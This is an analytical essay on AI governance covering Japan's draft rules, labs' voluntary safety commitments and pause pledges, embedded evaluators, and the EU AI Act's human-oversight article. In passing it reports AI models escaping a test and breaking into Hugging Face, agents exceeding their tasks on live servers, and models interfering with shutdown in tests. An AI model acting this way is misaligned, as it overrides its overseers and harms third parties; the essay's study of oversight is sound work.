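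Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the group to avoid duties that apply before a model's release. It wanted any incident reporting to fit with existing rules on cyber incidents and to cover only cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. This would keep trivial reports from overwhelming officials. But officials would also hear nothing about near misses, or about an agent that broke into an American company, even if the agent ran on a model that thousands of Japanese firms had just installed.

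Google's position on release matters most for shutdown. If the duty starts only when the service goes on sale, hospitals and banks may have connected their systems before officials discover that the provider has no tested way to halt its model. The secretariat's proposal did not settle how to treat research, development and the provision of services. The November 18 draft focuses on companies that provide AI services, so it is unclear whether it would cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in July.

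SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, argued that if the rules didn't reach services run from abroad, the burden would fall on the domestic companies that took precautions. It wanted a system that works the same way wherever the provider or its servers are, and asked that reporting duties not force companies to disclose more trade secrets than necessary.

The draft that followed a week later has much in common with these requests. It calls for consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets and less duplicate paperwork, and it covers foreign services with enough users in Japan. It doesn't give Google everything it asked for, since officials could demand information when serious harm is only a possibility.

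The overlap may mean that the companies raised sensible points. Members had discussed foreign enforcement on October 28, before the hearing. But a system built on repeated private consultation gives companies many chances to persuade officials. To counter this danger, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations. All six witnesses on November 11 were businesses that develop AI.

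### Reaching providers abroad

A reserve power only helps if companies believe the government can use it. Japanese officials could deliver an order to the American developer's Tokyo office, and a developer that wanted to keep selling to Japanese banks would probably obey. A provider with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore the order, and officials would struggle to collect the fine. Kyodo noted that the government still had to work out how to protect Japanese users if it brought American developers under the law.

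Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. Faisal named DeepSeek among the companies that the bill would cover, but an order could affect only the service that DeepSeek hosts, not the copies that Japanese companies have already downloaded. Members of the working group also worried about open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify. There may then be no original provider to take the safety measures, and the bill would have to either put the duty on the business running the copy or not cover the model.

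## Whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments

Japan's working group did not name the businesses that had failed to cooperate with the government's inquiries. AI companies' public promises since 2023 are easier to check. Most of the leading developers have published the safety documents they promised. Their record on promises to stop is much worse, because four have weakened those promises.

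### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

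In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. They then checked whether each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024, counting only evidence the company had made public. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

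OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%, although summaries of different versions of the paper give figures from 52% to 54%.

That average is a poor guide to frontier developers, because the list includes companies such as Salesforce and Palantir that mostly don't build frontier models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The companies whose models could do the most damage had the best record, but there was still no public evidence that they had done about a quarter of what they had promised.

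The companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.)

None of the 30 indicators asks whether people can oversee a model or shut it down, because the White House didn't ask for either. A few of them have some bearing on human control:

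| What the company promised | Why it matters for control | Who had public evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming that covers every listed risk | The list includes a model's ability to control other systems by itself | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Sharing information with government | Officials can't respond to a danger they don't know about | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | Someone inside the company needs the authority to act on a warning | Google and Inflection |
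| Protecting model weights | A developer can't shut down a stolen copy | Five companies, none of them for every indicator |

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof of action, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score zero if it didn't describe that security publicly, and it might have a good reason to keep the details from thieves.

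Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The study therefore measures how well companies document their promises more than how well they keep them. It is still useful because the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments and the public had little other evidence.

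A year after the first companies signed, the news site Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments expressly mention. This matters for oversight because a model that can copy itself is harder to shut down, since someone has to find all the copies. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

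The companies' own accounts don't settle whether they have kept their commitments. In January 2025 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, collected statements from signatories about their progress. Amazon's answer, sent by Schrantz (2025), lists "controllability" as one of eight dimensions of responsible AI but describes no way of halting a model. Google addressed each commitment in turn, and cited having signed another set of voluntary commitments, at Seoul, as evidence that it was sharing information about risks.

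### What the Seoul signatories promised about halting

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds.

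This is a much clearer promise about stopping than anything in the White House commitments. But it covers decisions to train or release a model, and it doesn't commit companies to having a tested way to halt agents that customers are already running. Each company also sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

Companies have a fairly good record of publishing the frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that adopted one after Anthropic published the first in 2023. But the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Index also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework.

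A promise to publish a document by a fixed date is easy to keep, and breaking it is embarrassing because anyone can see whether the document exists. Law may also explain part of the record, since the Index reports that five American developers published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached.

Japan started the Hiroshima Process in 2023 while chairing the G7 group of rich democracies. It produced a code of conduct with 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI. Companies can report how they follow the code through an OECD questionnaire. The first reports, in April 2025, came from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, but not DeepSeek.

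Leading American developers answered a voluntary questionnaire that Japan had championed, which is some evidence for the Japanese approach. But filling it in takes a few weeks of staff time at most. The companies describe their own practices, and nobody tests whether a stop mechanism they mention would work.

### Who can halt a model inside the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compiles the Index from public documents and a survey that lets companies get credit for work they haven't published. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ in existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

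The reviewers are hardly neutral. Stuart Russell backed California's SB 1047, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which sponsored SB 53. Each reviewer also chose how to weight the indicators, so another panel might have graded the companies quite differently.

The Index's findings about decision-making are more informative than its grades. The Index found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. xAI had thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release.

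These gaps could make a Seoul promise almost worthless. Suppose a test suggests, a week before launch, that a model has crossed a threshold. The engineers who ran the test can't stop the launch without the executives, who have already announced the date. The company might then call the result inconclusive without ever deciding to break its promise.

### Rewriting the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place before going further, and pause development and deployment if it couldn't. Other companies used the policy as a template for many of the frameworks they published.

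On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause. Some safeguards it had promised to adopt on its own became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the changes. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped crossing one would prompt governments to act, but they had moved slowly. It also thought some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

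Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls public but nonbinding. If a competitor adopts a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is similar.

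Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Whether it had is less clear, because since its second version the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. But this escape clause was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be firm. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

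Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They are probably right about Anthropic's choice in February, but the change is bad news for a government that relies on such promises. A promise to pause is only useful when a company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one largely because the disadvantage of pausing alone would be too great. The race argument for binding duties rests on the same reasoning.

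The Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI added such a condition in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each of these conditions is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer has one, then once one drops a safeguard, all the others can do the same.

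Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also retreated from bans on military uses of their models. Such bans are fairly easy to apply, so the problem isn't limited to safety thresholds that turned out to be hard to measure.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision may well improve a policy, but an outsider checking whether Anthropic kept a promise has to find out which version was in force at the time.

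### Slowing down without being made to

The best evidence for voluntary action came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay would last six weeks or more, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

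Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up about half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind. No law required the delay, and by then Anthropic's own policy no longer did either. A company can therefore do more than it has promised, as well as less.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because that pause followed a serious accident, it is weaker evidence of foresight than Anthropic's delay.

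In both cases the company decided when to stop, for how long, and what would count as enough improvement to restart. Governments can't plan around a delay if they learn about it from an essay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, had objected to companies making these decisions ad hoc in earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune in September that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead.

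*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how competition for recruits can spread voluntary safety practices. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The fact that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one gives this theory some support. But companies can copy each other just as easily when one weakens its commitments, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse for their own. Amodei himself doesn't think the race is enough, and he calls for legislation in the same essay.

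### Letting outsiders in

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the kind of access its employees have. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. METR publishes its own conclusions.

Under the earlier arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had to trust that it would also have allowed a harsher review to be published.

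The new access soon produced a disagreement. In its August risk report, Anthropic had judged that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR agreed about the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies had been making such judgements alone, and an outsider has now publicly questioned one.

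The public can't check the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to share its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

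Embedded evaluators are probably the most valuable voluntary measure so far for human oversight, because they could watch a company test its stop mechanism instead of reading about it. But they cannot order a halt, and they are there because the company invited them. If relations worsened after a damaging report, the company could remove them, because no law requires it to have embedded evaluators.

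### The accord's deadlines

The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House set December 31 as the deadline for hiring the auditors or evaluators. The companies also have to form internal safety teams by that date, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

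The accord avoids some of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. They recommended that promises be precise, target the right companies, and be publicly verifiable. A deadline for hiring an auditor is precise, and all six signatories are central to frontier AI. Anyone should be able to tell on January 1 whether a company has named its auditor.

It will be harder to tell whether the auditor can do the job. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that reads its policies but never examines its models. The January standards might prevent this if they specify what auditors may examine and whether companies must rehearse a shutdown.

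Even full compliance would be ambiguous evidence that voluntary guidance works. The same administration had forced Anthropic to disable two models in June, and Hashim and colleagues describe three bills before Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. A company that hires an auditor in these conditions may be keeping its word or trying to prevent a stricter law. If it is trying to prevent a law, its compliance would support backing guidance with law more than relying on guidance alone.

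### The chemical industry's experience

Chemical companies tried self-regulation decades before AI companies did, and researchers could measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on safety and pollution. Members had to adopt the program, but in its early years the association had no real penalty for those that did little to carry it out.

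Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic emissions from several thousand plants, from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. This let them examine which companies joined and whether members then improved faster than non-members.

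Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

In later work, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, but in a separate 2013 study they found fewer accidents at members' plants. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave the same way, they will be better at keeping promises that protect their own systems and customers than promises that protect strangers. For example, a developer would work harder to stop its agents from deleting a paying customer's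 files than to stop them from breaking into a company like Hugging Face.

The comparison with Responsible Care isn't exact. That program had well over a hundred members of very different sizes, so a small one could go unnoticed. Six frontier developers can't go unnoticed in the same way, and reporters and rivals watch them closely. But King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law required every plant to report its emissions, and no comparable record exists of how often AI agents ignore a stop command.

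### What is missing without a comparison group

The White House study gives no baseline for its 53%. It scored only companies that had signed, at one point in time. Suppose the signatories would have scored 45% before the commitments, and that similar companies that never signed went from 30% to 38% over the same period. The effect of signing would then be

(53 − 45) − (38 − 30) = 0

In this hypothetical example, all of the improvement would have happened anyway. If the companies that didn't sign had instead stayed at 30%, the same 53% would mean that signing added eight points. The numbers are invented because nobody has collected the real ones. Companies would have kept some promises without signing. For instance, all 16 reported what their models can do, information they also use to sell those models.

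Comparing AI companies that signed voluntary commitments with similar companies that didn't would show whether signing makes a difference. King and Lenox made this kind of comparison in the chemical industry. Neither comparison would show whether a binding duty works better, because that would require studying similar companies under a law with the same content.

A comparison group is hard to find. The EU and California regulate the same developers that signed the voluntary commitments, so a company that publishes a safety framework may be doing so because of the law or because of its commitment. Mistral is based in the EU and came last in the Index, but this is weak evidence against binding law because the Index stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce the EU's duties on these models. Developers that operate only in lightly regulated countries would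 make a poor comparison, because they also differ in size, resources and customers.

Even without a comparison group, the Anthropic case shows that a company can withdraw a promise to pause before it has to act on it, without any penalty from a regulator. A company can't withdraw a law, although a legislature can weaken one under pressure from the same companies. The training delay is likewise enough to show that at least one developer will make a substantial sacrifice that nobody required.

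None of the frontier-model duties in the EU, California or New York expressly requires a stop function, so the comparison can't be made for shutdown. The closest binding requirement in the EU is Article 14 of the AI Act.

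## What the EU's Article 14 requires, and whether mandated oversight works

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do, including stopping it. The article applies to the developer of a frontier model only if that developer also sells a high-risk system. Even where it applies, the article may achieve less than legislators hoped, because people who can overrule an AI system often follow its bad advice and reject its good advice.

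### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* (July 2026 text) requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Like Japan's guidance, it specifies the result and leaves the method open. A control panel that nobody could operate in time would presumably not meet this requirement.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from the system's intended use and from any misuse the company could reasonably foresee. The inclusion of rights helps explain why much of the article is about people judging an AI's output and only a small part is about stopping a machine.

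Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that acts alone needs more oversight than a program that only gives advice. It also divides the work between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, the business that uses it. The provider can build safeguards into the system "when technically feasible", specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. This seems to let a provider that can't build a reliable safeguard make the deployer responsible for it instead.

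Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows what each might mean for a recruiter using an AI hiring tool.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that the tool has started rejecting almost everyone over 50 |
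| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Read the application before looking at the AI's score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a probability or a ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview an applicant the tool rejected |
| Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Halt a batch before the rejection emails go out |

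The stop procedure must halt the system "in a safe state", but Article 14 sets no time limit and doesn't require anyone to rehearse a stop. A time limit would probably matter more than the stop button for an agent as fast as the one at PocketOS.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect's face out of a crowd on camera. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because if each person would wrongly accept one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a hundred. If the second person always agreed with the first, the rate would stay at one in ten. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false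 match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

### What the deployer must do

A stop button is of little use if the overseer would get into trouble for pressing it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it on them. They can largely decide how to organise this.

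Article 26 also comes closest of these rules to a duty to stop, whereas Article 14 requires only that someone be able to halt the system. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. The weakness is that the deployer has to recognise the danger itself, when suspending the system may disrupt its business.

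### The same model as a hiring tool and as a coding agent

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on an American developer's frontier model, and a European delivery company uses it to sort job applications. The tool is a high-risk system. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that this category includes systems that filter CVs and evaluate candidates, and that an employer can't avoid the classification just by adding a human in the loop. The software firm is the provider and the delivery company is the deployer. The American developer has separate duties for its model, but Article 14 doesn't make it responsible for the recruitment tool.

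This arrangement works fairly well for open-weight models. If the software firm had built its tool on a downloaded copy, the model's developer couldn't stop the tool. But the software firm would still have to provide a way to stop it, and could do so because it controls the program around the model.

Suppose the delivery company also uses an agent, built on the same model, to fix bugs in its software, and the agent goes beyond its task and accesses live servers. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, but not ordinary software maintenance. If the developer sells the agent only for coding, Article 14 normally won't apply, although this agent can do far more sudden damage than the hiring tool.

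How a developer advertises a general-purpose system could affect whether it counts as high-risk. If a provider presents such a system as useful for almost anything, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat it as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't help if the marketing promoted the system for recruitment. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that such systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar for providers.

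On this reading, an agent advertised to "every department, from HR to engineering" would need a stop function, while an identical agent sold only to programmers would not. This distinction makes sense for protecting job applicants, but it is a poor way to decide which agents need a stop function, because the damage an agent can do to a company's servers depends on its passwords and permissions. The guidelines also won't bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

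The delivery company could also become a provider by accident. According to the draft, a business may take on a provider's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the company's HR manager started using the coding agent to reject applicants, the company might have to supply oversight functions that it had no practical way to build into another firm's product.

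### Why frontier models fall outside the article

The Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and general-purpose models by what they can do. Legislators put human oversight in the rules for AI systems. This is understandable, because a recruiter can oversee a decision about an applicant, but a model that isn't part of a product makes no such decisions.

Article 14 concerns oversight while a high-risk system is in use, but some of the most serious losses of control may happen before there is a product. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so even a perfectly enforced Article 14 would not have stopped them.

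The code of practice for general-purpose models fills a small part of this gap. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment to define who at a company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories must allocate four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. That could help at Google DeepMind, where the Future of Life Institute found it unclear who could halt a deployment. But the commitment doesn't give whoever is responsible a tested way to halt the model.

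### The unfinished standards

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a stop function must work or how many mistakes an overseer may miss. The EU expects technical standards to settle much of this. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, the authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. Marcelin (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The delay is one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules, including Article 14, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated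 products.

A draft of the human oversight standard does exist. The German standards institute published it in August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and DIN took public comments until October 7. It has clauses on several matters that Article 14 leaves open:

- how much time a person has to react
- what to do when a person can't technically intervene in real time
- overseers who have too much to handle
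- testing for automation bias
- moving a system into a safe state

The clause on reaction time could be the most useful for agents. If the final version makes providers compare how fast a system can do harm with how fast a person can respond, a monitoring screen would be inadequate for a deletion that takes nine seconds. The provider would have to block the action in advance or make it reversible.

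The process for finalising the standards matters because the final version will decide much of what the law means in practice. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary shortcut that lets them skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the earlier consultation goes well. They would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version, so they might publish a standard with a flaw in its stop requirements even if an expert had pointed it out. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

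Until the standards are ready, companies have to rely on official advice. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a guideline on human oversight in December 2025 with practical recommendations to use in the meantime. Companies preparing for Europe's binding rule are therefore working from guidance, much as Japanese companies do, but the European companies have a date by which they must comply.

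Frontier models are further behind. According to Marcelin, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### Whether overseers catch an AI's mistakes

Nobody can compare companies before and after Article 14 because its duties don't apply yet. The best available evidence comes from studies of people who supervise or take advice from AI in other settings.

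In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made an early case for doubting that mandated oversight works. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded from existing research that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies may even make matters worse, because officials can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person supervising it. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

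The EU's data protection supervisor shares some of these doubts. Its paper (EDPS, 2025) treats several common beliefs about oversight as assumptions that need examining, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system.

The European Commission's research centre tested human oversight in an experiment on discrimination, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well on the task or repaid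 more of the loan.

About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did little good. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Those who chose without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and were also less likely to choose Italian applicants.

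Yet even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they ignored it so often that they earned no more than people without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

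This result is awkward for Article 14 because the overseers took on some of the AI's prejudice and lost most of the benefit of its accuracy. The experiment has limits, since the payments were only a few euros, adding numbers isn't much like a job, and the researchers warn that they may have overestimated how well their AI would perform on new applicants. Still, the overseers were professionals working on the kind of decision the Act covers. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

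Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why formal authority may not be enough. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override the AI and whether their past decisions had turned out well. Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to give overseers that feedback.

Participants in an American experiment followed the AI much more often. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people, recruited online, to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand made them 13% more likely to choose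 candidates who didn't fit a stereotype about the job. The participants weren't professional recruiters and no one's job depended on the result, which may partly explain why they followed the AI more readily than the Europeans did.

Article 26 relies heavily on training, so it matters whether training helps. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice throughout, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap that widened to 14 percentage points after statistical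 adjustment.

So a course longer than most office workers would get didn't protect these doctors from bad advice. But the trial was small and had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may be due to the second group missing out on good advice rather than being misled by the errors. The trial also can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

### Overseeing an agent that asks all day

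A recruiter or a doctor judges one recommendation at a time, but someone supervising a coding agent may get hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, which makes oversight harder even for an alert person.

Imagine 1,000 requests, of which two are dangerous. The supervisor blocks 80% of dangerous requests and mistakenly blocks 5% of harmless ones. The expected results are

dangerous requests blocked: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6

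harmless requests blocked: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9

About 97% of the requests this supervisor blocks would be harmless. After interrupting useful work about 30 times for every real danger, most people would start to approve requests more readily or switch the approvals off. Reading them all would also take more than five and a half hours, at 20 seconds each.

Anthropic's data on its coding agent suggest that users do switch approvals off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company reported that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. This may be a sensible way to use their attention, but the figures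 don't measure how many dangerous actions users caught.

For fast agents, the ability to reverse an output may be more useful than a stop button. If a company keeps deleted files for a week where the agent can't reach them, a supervisor who notices the mistake an hour later can still restore them. Article 14 mentions reversing outputs, and the draft standard has a clause on it. A supervisor can't undo a payment that has left the bank or an attack on another company, so those actions must be blocked before they happen.

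In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so meeting a duty to provide a working stop function also depends on unfinished technical work. If a legislature requires such a function before engineers know how to guarantee one, a company has to keep the system off the market, limit what it can do, or claim compliance with a mechanism that may fail.

### Documents, named people and liability

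Defenders of a legal duty can reply that it is useful even if overseers perform badly, because it leaves evidence that others can check. Suppose the delivery company's recruiter approved 4,000 AI rejections in four hours. The logs should help an authority see that the recruiter spent less than four seconds on each one, on average. The authority could then ask who set that workload and whether the recruiter had the training Article 26 requires. Without a duty to keep logs and assign someone to oversee the AI, the company might have nothing to hand over.

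The duty can also help people who suffer harm. The EU's new product liability directive covers software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It requires courts to presume a product was defective if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The directive mainly covers injuries and damage to private property or data, so it would do little for a rejected job applicant or for a company whose servers an AI agent wiped.

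This is a good reply, but its strength depends on the quality of the documents. IAPP reports that teams asked to prove they have assigned human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who would take the blame, but not whether that person saw the AI's output or could have changed it.

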